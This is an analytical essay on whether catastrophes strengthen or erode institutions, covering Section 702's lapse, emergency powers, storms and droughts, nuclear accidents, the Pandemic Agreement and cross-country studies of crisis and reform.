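In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly ordered the National Security Agency to intercept some communications without warrants. The *New York Times* revealed the programme in 2005, and in 2008 Congress legalised a version of it as Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 let agencies target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each one. The agencies also collected those foreigners' messages with Americans, which the FBI could then search without a warrant.

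Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024, the last time for only two years. The 2024 renewal made 56 changes, but supporters and critics still disagree about their effect, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026). In April 2026 Congress extended the deadline by ten days and then by 45, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

On 11 June the House rejected another extension by 218 votes to 198, with 19 Republicans among the opponents (DeCamp, *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*, 2026). Some of them wanted a warrant requirement for searches involving Americans. Democratic support had collapsed after President Trump chose a loyalist, the mortgage official Bill Pulte, to run the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*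 (Sledge, 2026).

Section 702 expired the next day, but surveillance under it continued because existing court orders stay valid until they run out (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March 2026, and Sledge gives the last day as 17 March 2027. After that, the government will generally need a separate order for each target and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which is roughly the rule Congress wrote in 1978. If that rule returns, this part of the post-2001 expansion of surveillance powers will have been almost fully reversed after a quarter of a century.

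Supporters of Section 702 are trying to prevent that. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wants to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress takes over. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wants to act now because he expects "a very different 702" next year. In June, two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

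### Who gained from the new powers

Bush's approval rating rose from 51% to 90% after the attacks, and he won re-election in 2004, but his party lost Congress in 2006 and the presidency in 2008. The lasting gains in power went to the executive branch, whichever party held it, and Barack Obama kept most of the powers he inherited. A stronger presidency is less dangerous than a ruler whom voters can't remove, but every later president inherits the same powers, and so would one with worse intentions.

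Courts regained some oversight of detention. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that an American held as an enemy fighter must be able to challenge the detention before a neutral decision-maker. In 2008 it ruled that foreigners held at Guantánamo Bay, the American naval base in Cuba, could contest their detention in federal court. By then the government had sent home about two thirds of the roughly 780 men it had held there, some after years without a hearing.

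After the attacks, the United States had somewhat more state capacity but, for long periods, less accountability and a weaker rule of law. Elections stayed competitive. The attacks strengthened incumbents, but much less than emergencies have in some other democracies.

### States of emergency in other democracies

Lührmann and Rooney tried to measure how often emergencies damage democracy, and they describe their method in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). They used scores from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which asks more than 3,000 experts to rate countries' political institutions. They identified 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down, matched these with records of declared emergencies, and allowed for other influences such as economic development and inequality.

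*Autocratization by Decree* reports a 75% relative increase in the risk of democratic erosion during an emergency. If a democracy normally had a 2% chance of eroding in a given year, an emergency would raise it to 3.5%, so most emergencies would still pass without lasting harm. But 86% of the democracies that declined significantly during an emergency ended up collapsing.

Turkey is their main example. After a failed coup in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used emergency decrees to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000. But Turkish democracy was already declining, and a coup attempt can itself damage a democracy. Some of the link may also come from how experts score countries. An emergency often suspends rights, so a country's score can fall even if the government later restores them.

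COVID-19 allows a somewhat better test, because the virus reached nearly every country within months and few governments could have invented the crisis. The V-Dem Institute tracked whether governments broke democratic standards, for example by setting no time limit on emergency powers, enforcing rules abusively or restricting the media. Its report *Autocratization Turns Viral* (2021) counted major violations in nine democracies, moderate ones in 23, and major or moderate ones in 55 autocracies. The direct effect on countries' overall democracy scores in 2020 was limited. V-Dem researchers found no sign that countries whose governments broke more of these standards had fewer deaths.

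In most democracies the emergency powers ended. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired after two years, as Parliament had planned. In 2021 voters in Pennsylvania amended the state's constitution so that a governor's disaster declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Spain's constitutional court ruled that the country's first lockdown had been unlawful, but only a year after the lockdown ended.

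Hungary followed Higgs's pattern more closely. In March 2020 its parliament let the government rule by decree with no end date. Parliament ended that emergency in June but created a new kind of health emergency that was easier to declare. In 2022 the government cited the war in Ukraine to justify further rule by decree, and it was still ruling by decree in 2025.

### Storms and island governments

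Unlike the declaration of an emergency, the timing of a storm is outside a government's control. *Storm Autocracies* (Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu, 2022) uses this difference to study island countries from 1950 to 2020. Of the 47 countries it lists, 35 had at least one major storm and 12 had none. A storm often crosses most of a small island, so nearly everyone feels its effects.

The researchers measured democracy on a scale from −10 to 10. In the year after a major storm, an island country's score was about 0.7 points lower than expected, or 3.5% of the scale. The gap lasted six or seven years. Scores had shown almost no downward trend before the storms. The researchers found no such effect in coastal or landlocked countries, where a storm usually reaches a smaller part of the population.

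Rahman and colleagues explain the fall as an exchange of relief for loyalty. The government first decides whether to help and how much freedom to allow, and citizens then decide whether to rebel. People left without food or shelter are likely to revolt, and putting down a revolt costs more than sending aid, so the government sends aid. People who receive it have more to lose from a revolt, so they put up with the government also taking away some of their rights.

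The Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo has been used as a model of how a disaster can help a ruler become a dictator. A hurricane killed about 2,000 people in Santo Domingo less than a month after he took office in 1930. He organised relief quickly, and the congress suspended constitutional guarantees. By 1934 he had silenced the opposition or driven it underground. But Trujillo had come to power through the army and a rigged election, so he would probably have become a dictator without the hurricane.

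Other results fit this explanation. Across all countries, scores fell further where storms left a larger share of people homeless, but the share killed made no clear difference. Foreign disaster aid rose in storm years, and political rights shrank when it rose, while ordinary development aid was associated with better rights. But donors presumably send more disaster aid after worse storms, so the damage itself may explain the link between disaster aid and shrinking rights.

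I would not put too much weight on the exact size of the effect. Island countries' average score was almost the same after years with major storms (4.72) as after years without them (4.68). The effect appears only after adjusting for each country's usual score and long-run trend. That is a reasonable method, but the result then depends on estimating those trends correctly.

To trade relief for loyalty, a government must also control the relief. After Haiti's 2010 earthquake, donors bypassed the government with nearly all their aid, so it had little to offer in return.

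### Droughts and democracy in Africa

The best evidence on the other side comes from Brückner and Ciccone's *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (2011). They studied sub-Saharan Africa, where a dry year cuts farm income. Bad government can also make a country poor, so simply comparing income and democracy would mix up cause and effect. They therefore used only income changes that followed changes in rainfall within each country, because governments cannot control rainfall.

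After a temporary 1% fall in income, a country's chance of becoming democratic rose by 1.3 percentage points. In the 2008 version of the paper, a 5% fall raised that chance by about 7 points, and rainfall had no effect on whether democracies became autocracies.

The explanation is that people lose less by protesting when their harvest has failed. Because the drought is brief, they can't rely on a ruler's promise to share more wealth later. Once the rain returns, the protests will fade and he will have little reason to keep his word. Protesters therefore hold out for something harder to take back, such as elections.

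Drought may affect politics in other ways, such as raising urban food prices or driving people into cities. Many African countries adopted multi-party elections in the early 1990s, when the Cold War had ended and donors were pressing for reform. Dry years may have helped decide which governments gave way first, in a period when many were likely to do so anyway.

### Why rulers gain from some shocks and lose from others

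The contrast between storms and droughts may come partly from how democratic the countries were beforehand. The islands were fairly democratic on average, so they could become much less so. Most African governments in the 1980s were autocracies, so change was likely to mean more democracy. A shock that simply unsettled politics could produce both results.

A storm also brings in foreign aid that a ruler can hand out, while a drought cuts the taxes he would use to buy support. Looking decisive is easier after a hurricane than during a long dry season. Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that voters punish the ruling party for bad weather, but fewer do so when the government responds vigorously.

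A government's fate after a terrorist attack can also depend on whether people blame it. In March 2004, bombs on trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people three days before a general election. Spain's government insisted that the Basque separatist group ETA was responsible, while evidence mounted that Islamist militants had done it. Many voters thought ministers were hiding the truth, or that Spain's part in the Iraq war had made it a target. The governing party, which had led in the polls, lost the election.

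Governments can keep emergency powers more easily when the law sets no end date, because opponents then have to win a vote to remove a power, rather than supporters having to win one to renew it. That difference helped to end Section 702 and to preserve the 2001 authorisation of force, which had no end date. However, Congress tends to put end dates on the powers it trusts least, so some of those powers might have ended soon anyway. An end date guarantees a debate, but Congress can still keep the power, as it did when it made 14 sections of the Patriot Act permanent.

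American law on national emergencies is weaker than Congress intended. A 1976 law let a majority of both houses end an emergency without the president's consent, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling invalidated that procedure. When both houses voted in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution, and they lacked the two-thirds majorities to override him. Presidents have also kept renewing the emergency Bush declared three days after the 2001 attacks.

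South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly asks him to. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it in December 2024, opposition parties held a majority in the assembly. Within about three hours, 190 members, including some from Yoon's own party, reached the chamber and voted unanimously against it. He lifted martial law before dawn, and the constitutional court removed him from office the following April. Turkey's parliament could also have ended Erdoğan's emergency, but his allies controlled it and extended the emergency seven times. The Turkish constitutional court declined to review his decrees.

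Voters can reverse an emergency even when courts fail to check it. Indira Gandhi's government declared an emergency in India in 1975 and used it to jail opponents and censor newspapers. The supreme court ruled that prisoners could not challenge their detention. Gandhi called an election in 1977, apparently expecting to win, and lost. The next parliament amended the constitution so that a government could no longer declare such an emergency over "internal disturbance".

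## Chernobyl, COVID-19 and international rules

Courts, parliaments and voters can limit how a government uses an emergency, but nobody has that power over all governments. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a catastrophe can lead to international rules only by changing what governments are willing to sign.

Researchers looking for lessons for AI have proposed five conditions that make a catastrophe more likely to produce better institutions: a suitable international body already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main powers' interests are aligned, and a solution is ready. Nuclear energy is a useful first case because governments faced one enormous shock before any specialised body existed and three well-known reactor accidents afterwards.

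### The Baruch Plan

The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed more than 100,000 people. By the following March, an American committee had proposed giving an international Atomic Development Authority a worldwide monopoly over most dangerous nuclear activities, including uranium mining. The idea came largely from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Inspectors might struggle to tell a peaceful plant from a military one, but if only the authority could own such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

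President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch's one major change was to add penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and introducing controls afterwards.

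The order mattered because a deal that collapsed halfway would leave one side exposed. Suppose Soviet leaders valued a completed deal at 10, their own bomb without a deal at 6, and an American monopoly at 0. Under Baruch's plan they would have to stop their bomb programme early and hope that the Americans later kept their promise. Accepting would make sense only if they thought the chance of the Americans keeping it was above 60%.

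Stalin almost certainly thought it was much lower. In August 1945 he had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Soviet documents showing that in November 1946 he agreed to propose international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and had expected Truman to keep his.

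The Americans were also inflexible. Time's *The Inflexibles* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were unhappy about this, and that only Australia and Brazil still supported Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown. The UN's atomic energy commission nevertheless approved his plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan then went to the Security Council, where it had no chance of passing because the Soviet Union could veto it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

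Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that radical control schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, though the support may be shallow or cynical. The 1946 vote fits this well, since governments could support the plan knowing they would probably never have to carry it out. A more flexible American position might have won over more allies, but it probably would not have stopped Stalin's bomb programme.

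Governments did create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, but with far weaker powers. It promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a stuck valve and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Little radioactivity escaped and nobody was killed, but some 140,000 people left the area. A presidential commission blamed poor training and complacent regulation. The accident improved American safety institutions quite quickly. The federal regulator tightened its rules on operators and emergency planning, and within nine months the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shows managers how their plants compare with others.

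The accident harmed no other country, and no treaty followed. Other countries sent observers and reviewed their own plants. In 1984 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on how countries could help one another after an accident, and in 1985 it added others on sharing information about radioactive releases that cross borders.

### Five months after Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radioactivity two days later. Fallout spread over much of Europe, and Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year.

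The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records the agency's response to Chernobyl. On 21 May the agency's board decided to call a meeting of government experts to draft two treaties. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July, including the United States, the Soviet Union, and Iran and Iraq, which were at war with each other. They reached consensus on both texts by 15 August. Later that month, Soviet experts gave a detailed account of the accident at a review meeting in Vienna. The agency's General Conference adopted the treaties on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

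The notification treaty needed acceptance from only three states to take effect, and it did so on 27 October. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

Chernobyl probably caused this change, and few cases in this field allow such a close comparison of before and after. The same agency had published guidelines on the same subjects one and two years earlier, but its members had left them voluntary. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, explains that after the accident most members thought the rules had to be binding, partly because the Soviet Union had failed to warn anyone.

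But the treaties require little of states. A state must promptly tell others about an accident that may send significant radioactivity across a border, and say where and when it happened. The list of facilities covers reactors, fuel plants and waste stores but leaves out nuclear weapons, so states can choose whether to report an accident with a weapon. They can also opt out of binding arbitration. Under the second treaty, each state decides whether it can give the help another requests, as the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* explains. Neither treaty deals with preventing accidents.

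The 1986 treaty only required governments to send a warning, whereas Baruch had asked them to give up mines, factories and a veto. This probably explains much of the difference in speed. States did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994. It relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and has no penalties.

Chernobyl was probably one of several causes of the Soviet Union's collapse. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader at the time, went further in 2006, writing that it was perhaps the real cause. The accident discredited official secrecy, and anger about the accident strengthened independence movements in Ukraine and Belarus. But Gorbachev had begun his reforms before it, and falling oil prices and nationalism elsewhere also weakened the state.

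### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Experts rated the accident at the top of the international scale, the same level as Chernobyl. More than 150,000 people left their homes, but the wind carried most of the radioactivity over the Pacific.

In September 2011 the IAEA's members endorsed a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 convention to require a higher standard for new plants and upgrades to existing ones. Several countries with large nuclear industries, including the United States, opposed this, and in 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

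The existing agency, a well-understood cause and a specific proposal were not enough this time. Other countries had suffered little, and the proposal would have cost plant owners a lot of money. The 1986 treaties had also already filled the most obvious gap, so a new treaty had less to add.

Japan's nuclear regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 parliament replaced it with a more independent one, which imposed stricter standards and refused to let some reactors restart. As after Three Mile Island, institutions changed more in the country that had the accident than they did internationally.

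### The Pandemic Agreement

Official counts put deaths from COVID-19 at more than 7 million. Chatham House, a British research institute, cites estimates of between 19.2 million and 36.3 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic. The range is wide because many countries do not register every death.

The binding International Health Regulations already required members of the World Health Organization (WHO) to report serious health threats. Members agreed a major revision in 2005, two years after the respiratory disease SARS killed about 800 people. They had been working on it since 1995, so SARS sped it up more than caused it. Even by the lowest estimate, excess deaths from COVID-19 were more than 20,000 times the toll from SARS, yet agreement took longer after COVID-19.

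European Council President Charles Michel proposed a pandemic treaty in late 2020. WHO members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate one, then missed their May 2024 deadline. PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025) reports that a committee approved the text on 19 May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The abstainers included Italy, Poland, Russia, Iran and Egypt, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025). The WHO's assembly adopted the text by consensus the next day.

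No country can sign the agreement yet, because negotiators left the hardest question, how to share dangerous pathogens and the products made from them, to an annex they have not finished. After it opens for signature, 60 countries must ratify it. Under the agreement's outline, countries would share samples and genetic sequences quickly. During a pandemic, participating companies would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO, at least half of that free.

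The dispute is mainly about trust. A country with a new virus loses its bargaining power once it shares the sequence, and must then rely on a promise. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it expected companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Developing countries therefore want companies to sign binding contracts when they get access, according to *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026). Under the African countries' proposal, countries or regions would keep control of samples and data, and a manufacturer would have to sign one agreement with the country or region and another with the WHO.

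The other side fears that conditions would slow research and that companies might get the sequences elsewhere. The European Union also insists that any sharing of technology by companies be voluntary. According to Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* (2026), the talks would probably have been easier if the main agreement had contained firmer commitments on technology. The United States is making separate deals with some African countries, which could let important data bypass the WHO system.

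In May 2026 the WHO's assembly gave negotiators up to another year. In October the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration urging them to finish, by 153 votes to three, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against (Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026)). When negotiators met for the ninth time in November, the African group restated that access and benefits must be on an equal footing (Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026)). Negotiators aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

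Amending the International Health Regulations was easier. In June 2024 WHO members agreed on changes that include a new, higher level of alert called a pandemic emergency. Most countries had ten months to reject these changes, and even unenthusiastic governments were bound from September 2025 if they did nothing. By contrast, a country stays outside the Pandemic Agreement unless it acts to join. The United States rejected the changes to the regulations. *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that Italy also opposed them on the grounds of national sovereignty.

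Chatham House argues that COVID-19 produced "little or no durable international architecture" for similar threats. This is slightly too harsh given the amended regulations, but fair about the treaty so far.

### Health institutions after COVID-19

The WHO came out of the pandemic weaker. On his first day back in office, Donald Trump, who blamed it for mishandling the outbreak, ordered the United States, then its largest funder, to leave. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The WHO cut its proposed budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, though members also agreed to raise their dues by 20% (WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025)). The higher dues are an improvement because the WHO can spend them as it needs, whereas donors usually attach conditions to voluntary gifts.

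By September 2021 at least 26 American states had passed laws that permanently weakened public health authority, according to a count by Kaiser Health News. Ohio's legislature, for example, overrode the governor's veto to give itself the power to cancel health orders. Some of these states left officials with less power than they had before the pandemic, which is the opposite of the ratchet effect. Their legislators gained a way to hold officials to account, but the states are less able to act quickly in the next epidemic, which may be deadlier.

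Trust in scientists first rose, then fell. In surveys by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, the share of people worldwide who trusted scientists "a lot" rose from 34% in 2018 to 43% in 2020. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found that 87% of adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020 but only 73% did in late 2023, though the figure then recovered slightly. Confidence fell much further among Republicans than among Democrats, so the pandemic's effect is hard to separate from party politics.

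American funding for preparedness rose during the pandemic and then faced cuts, repeating an older pattern. Federal grants that help states prepare for health emergencies rose after the attacks of 2001 to about $940 million a year, then fell gradually to $675 million by 2020. Congress spent far more during the pandemic. In March 2025 the US health department cancelled more than $11 billion of pandemic-era grants, though courts blocked much of the cut in states that sued. A new Pandemic Fund at the World Bank raised roughly $2 billion in its first two years, but the WHO and the World Bank had estimated that poorer countries needed about $10.5 billion a year in extra foreign help.

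The pandemic also brought gains. Drug companies had an mRNA vaccine in use within 11 months of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. mRNA vaccines give cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, and researchers can adapt the method to new viruses quickly. The method depended on decades of earlier work, and it is a technology more than an institution. Political support for it has also weakened, and in August 2025 the US government wound down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million.

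Wastewater monitoring is closer to an institutional gain. Infected people shed traces of a virus into sewers, often before they see a doctor, so laboratories can spot an outbreak without testing anyone. Before 2020, health agencies used this method mainly to look for polio. The United States began a national programme in 2020, and the European Union added health monitoring of sewage to its wastewater law in 2024.

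Some poorer countries also became better able to handle outbreaks. Ethiopia's health minister said that COVID-19 led to major investment in laboratories, oxygen supplies and staff, and that this helped with later outbreaks (WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026)). In 2021 the WHO set up a centre for detecting outbreaks, and in October 2026 it gave the centre the goal of spotting new threats within 24 hours.

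### Testing the five conditions

For comparison, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1987, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, chemicals suspected of destroying ozone. The ratings below are rough.

| Shock | Existing body | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Aligned interests | Ready solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
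| Atomic bombs, 1945 | Only the new UN | Yes | Threatened | No | Yes | No treaty |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Voluntary guidelines |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Binding treaty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two binding treaties |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Yes | Non-binding plan |
| COVID-19, health regulations | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Binding changes |
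| COVID-19, sharing annex | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Unfinished |

A clear cause seems to be the least necessary condition for reform. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol shortly before scientists confirmed that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole, and they amended the International Health Regulations while still arguing about whether COVID-19 came from an animal market or a laboratory. That dispute did make cooperation between China and the United States harder.

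Only aligned interests match the result in every row, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the easiest way to tell whether governments' interests were aligned is to see whether they signed. One can avoid this circular reasoning by asking beforehand what those who have to obey a rule would give up. Governments give up little by warning their neighbours about a reactor accident. Limiting CFCs would have been expensive, but the chemical company DuPont expected to sell substitutes and had dropped its opposition. The Baruch Plan, the Swiss amendment and the sharing annex all asked powerful states or companies to give up something valuable.

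Chatham House's rival list includes harm that falls equally on all the major powers. Chernobyl counts against this, because the Soviet Union and the United States both supported the treaties even though the Soviet Union suffered far more than anyone else and the United States hardly at all. The major powers also quarrelled over COVID-19, although it hit all of them.

Seven rows are too few to settle the matter, since five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways. The researchers who proposed the conditions also chose their cases partly because they were well documented and often cited, and people tend to cite disasters that led to change. Less familiar cases fit the conditions less well. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912, 13 countries signed a convention on safety at sea within two years, although no permanent international body for shipping existed. In 1976 a chemical plant at Seveso,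 in Italy, released a cloud of toxic dioxin that harmed only people nearby. Six years later the European Community passed a law on industrial accidents that bound all its members.

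## What studies of many crises show, and how the cases differ

People remember the *Titanic* and Seveso partly because new rules followed. To avoid studying only disasters that led to reform, economists collect every crisis of a given kind across dozens of countries and check what came after each one. Most of this research concerns economic crises and economic reforms, because data on inflation and tariffs are much easier to find than data on how honest courts are. Much of it starts from a model of why governments delay changes that everyone expects.

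### Why groups delay reform

In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (1989; final version 1991), Alesina and Drazen argue that governments let deficits and inflation run on for years, even when everyone agrees that they must end, because of a war of attrition over who pays.

In the model, a shock cuts the government's tax revenue. The government covers the gap by borrowing and printing money, and the resulting inflation hurts everyone. Only higher taxes can end the inflation, but two groups disagree about who should pay them. The group that gives in first pays the larger share. Each group knows how badly inflation hurts its own members but can only guess how badly it hurts the other group.

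A group does best to hold out for another month as long as

p × G > C

where p is the chance that the other group gives in during that month, G is what the first group saves if that happens, and C is what another month of inflation costs it. G is proportional to 2α − 1, the difference between the two shares.

Suppose two groups must split $100 billion in new taxes, and the one that gives in first pays $70 billion while the other pays $30 billion. Outlasting the other group saves $40 billion, so if a group has a 5% chance of doing so this month, waiting is worth $2 billion. It will hold out if inflation costs it $1 billion a month, but give in if a crisis raises that cost to $3 billion. With a more even split of $55 billion and $45 billion, waiting would be worth only $0.5 billion, and the group would give in without a crisis. Alesina and Drazen therefore expect longer delays in more polarised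 countries.

The wait can also end without a new shock. Each month a rival holds out is evidence that it is tougher than the other group had hoped, so eventually one side gives in. Alesina and Drazen reject the idea that countries simply wait until "things get really bad", because people can see the deterioration coming.

Drazen and Grilli argue that a crisis can be welcome because it shortens this wait, but it helps only if agreement comes soon enough to offset the higher monthly cost. In the example, four years of inflation at $1 billion a month cost the group $48 billion. A crisis at $3 billion a month costs it $30 billion if agreement comes after ten months, but $60 billion if agreement takes twenty.

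In the model, the settlement need not be fair or democratic. Raymond Poincaré's successful programme in France in 1926 closely resembled one he had proposed in 1924. The difference was that the right had since consolidated its power, and the burden fell mostly on the working class. The same happened in Italy between 1922 and 1924, Mussolini's first years in office. Germany ended its hyperinflation in November 1923 after an enabling act let the government impose fiscal measures by decree. Israel did better in 1985, when an elected unity government ended very high inflation, though workers again bore much of the burden. Breaking a deadlock can therefore stop inflation while making a government less accountable.

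### Tests with economic data

*Fractionalization, Crises, and Reform* (Mahmalat 2020) describes a 2001 study in which Drazen and William Easterly ranked countries by how bad their economic figures were in one year, then looked at the same countries five years later. Countries with the most extreme inflation later had lower inflation than countries that had started with moderate inflation. The same was true of black-market premiums, the gap between the official price of foreign currency and the price on the street. But the pattern appeared almost entirely at values above 1,000%, which few countries ever reach. Drazen and Easterly found little or no improvement after recessions, budget deficits or current account deficits.

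Some of the fall in inflation would have happened anyway, because extreme values rarely last. But that can't easily explain why inflation fell below the level in countries with milder problems, so the fall is fairly good evidence that very high inflation leads to action. However, low inflation is not itself an institution, and Drazen and Easterly inferred reforms from the better figures without observing any.

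In *Who Adjusts and When?* (2006), Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi also found that governments were more likely to bring down deficits and inflation during a crisis. New governments, governments with large majorities and executives under few constraints were the most likely to succeed. Weak constraints thus help a government stabilise prices, but they also make it easier to abuse an emergency.

In *Crises, What Crises?*, Campos, Hsiao and Nugent (2010) compared economic and political crises in about 100 countries between 1960 and 2000. They measured political crises partly by counting revolutions and assassinations, and looked at whether governments then freed trade and loosened labour laws. Economic crises had weak effects or hindered reform, according to a column by Campos and Nugent on Credit Writedowns. Political crises often led to freer trade but also to stricter labour laws. Campos and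 Nugent think political crises matter more because they disrupt the coalitions that had blocked change.

Aaron Tornell reported something similar in 1998. Trade reform followed 60% of economic crises that coincided with drastic political change, but 27% of those that did not. This difference is hard to interpret because the political change and the reform may have the same cause. If people who want free trade overthrow a government that opposes it, for example, the upheaval itself may add little to the chance of reform.

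### Financial crises in autocracies and democracies

*Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues, 2021) is one of the most careful tests. It uses data on 306 banking, inflation and debt crises and follows 70 countries from 1973 to 2006. Yearly scores from 0 to 1 measure how far each country's government had liberalised seven areas of the economy, from farm prices to banking. The paper compares the change in scores in the five years from the start of a crisis with the change in countries not in crisis.

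None of the seven areas became significantly freer after a crisis. In banking and in two measures of openness to foreign money, scores fell by 6% to 9% of their average. Democracies showed no significant change in any area. In autocracies, the banking score fell by about 17% of the average and openness to foreign capital by about 14%. The size of these declines is uncertain, because the fall in openness to capital shrank from 0.080 to 0.021 once Gokmen and colleagues accounted for how liberal each country had been beforehand. Fidrmuc and Mayes, in *Crises, Reforms and Ideology*, also found little evidence that crises generally bring reform.

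Gokmen and colleagues attribute the retreat from reform in autocracies to rulers' fear of losing power. After a crisis, protests against the government rose by about 70% of their usual level, and rulers short of money could still keep their business allies loyal by protecting them from competition. Autocracies that survived rolled back reforms, entrenching their rulers, while those that became democracies did not.

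The rulers had good reason to be afraid, because in the five years from the start of a financial crisis, the yearly chance that an autocracy would become a democracy rose by 2 percentage points, roughly doubling. Democracies did not become more likely to turn into autocracies. This matters more than the banking result for whether catastrophes improve institutions, since wider political rights are plainly an improvement and free movement of capital may not be. It also agrees with Brückner and Ciccone's finding that African countries were more likely to democratise after droughts.

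But the average rate implies only about 27 such transitions in the dataset. Several were in Latin America, where dictatorships fell during the 1980s debt crisis while their neighbours were also becoming democratic. Gokmen and colleagues allowed for worldwide trends, but not for regional ones like this.

Democracies usually survive financial crises, but their politics become more extreme. In *Going to Extremes* (2016), Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries since 1870. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average, so a party with 10% would rise to about 13%. Government majorities also shrank. Ordinary recessions did not have these effects.

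Alesina and colleagues found that governments with large majorities are the most likely to act, and governments tend to lose those majorities after a financial crisis. This may explain why democracies in the other study reformed so little. Votes for the far right can lead to a change in institutions, as they did in Germany after 1930, though they are not such a change themselves.

### Why the results conflict

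Mahmalat and Curran (2018), in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, compared 19 studies and found that most of the widely discussed links between crisis and reform were inconclusive. One reason is that researchers define crises differently. Three of the studies used similar data on reform, but the one that counted inflation as a crisis above 50% a year found no effect on financial reform, while the two that set the threshold at 20% found an effect. According to Mahmalat, 32 of the 44 crisis measures in the 19 studies relied on fixed thresholds like these. A threshold that suits one country may be wrong for another, since 20% inflation would cause outrage in Switzerland but be fairly low for Argentina.

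The kind of reform also matters. A government can cut a tariff quickly, but rewriting labour law takes years of bargaining with unions and employers. Researchers also combine regions where the same crisis may have different effects. Campos and colleagues analysed regions separately and found such large differences that they doubted the regions should be combined.

Studies disagree partly because they select cases differently. A study of 24 developing countries found that an economic downturn had preceded about 80% of privatisations, while a study of 50 countries found that privatisation was, if anything, more likely in good times. The 80% figure is a share of privatisations, so it leaves out downturns after which governments sold nothing.

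Other results depend on small choices of method. One team studied 35 countries and concluded that balance-of-payments crises speed up financial reform while banking crises set it back. When a critic added a measure of institutional quality, several of the findings no longer held. Another team then used data on 62 countries, and the effect of institutional quality disappeared.

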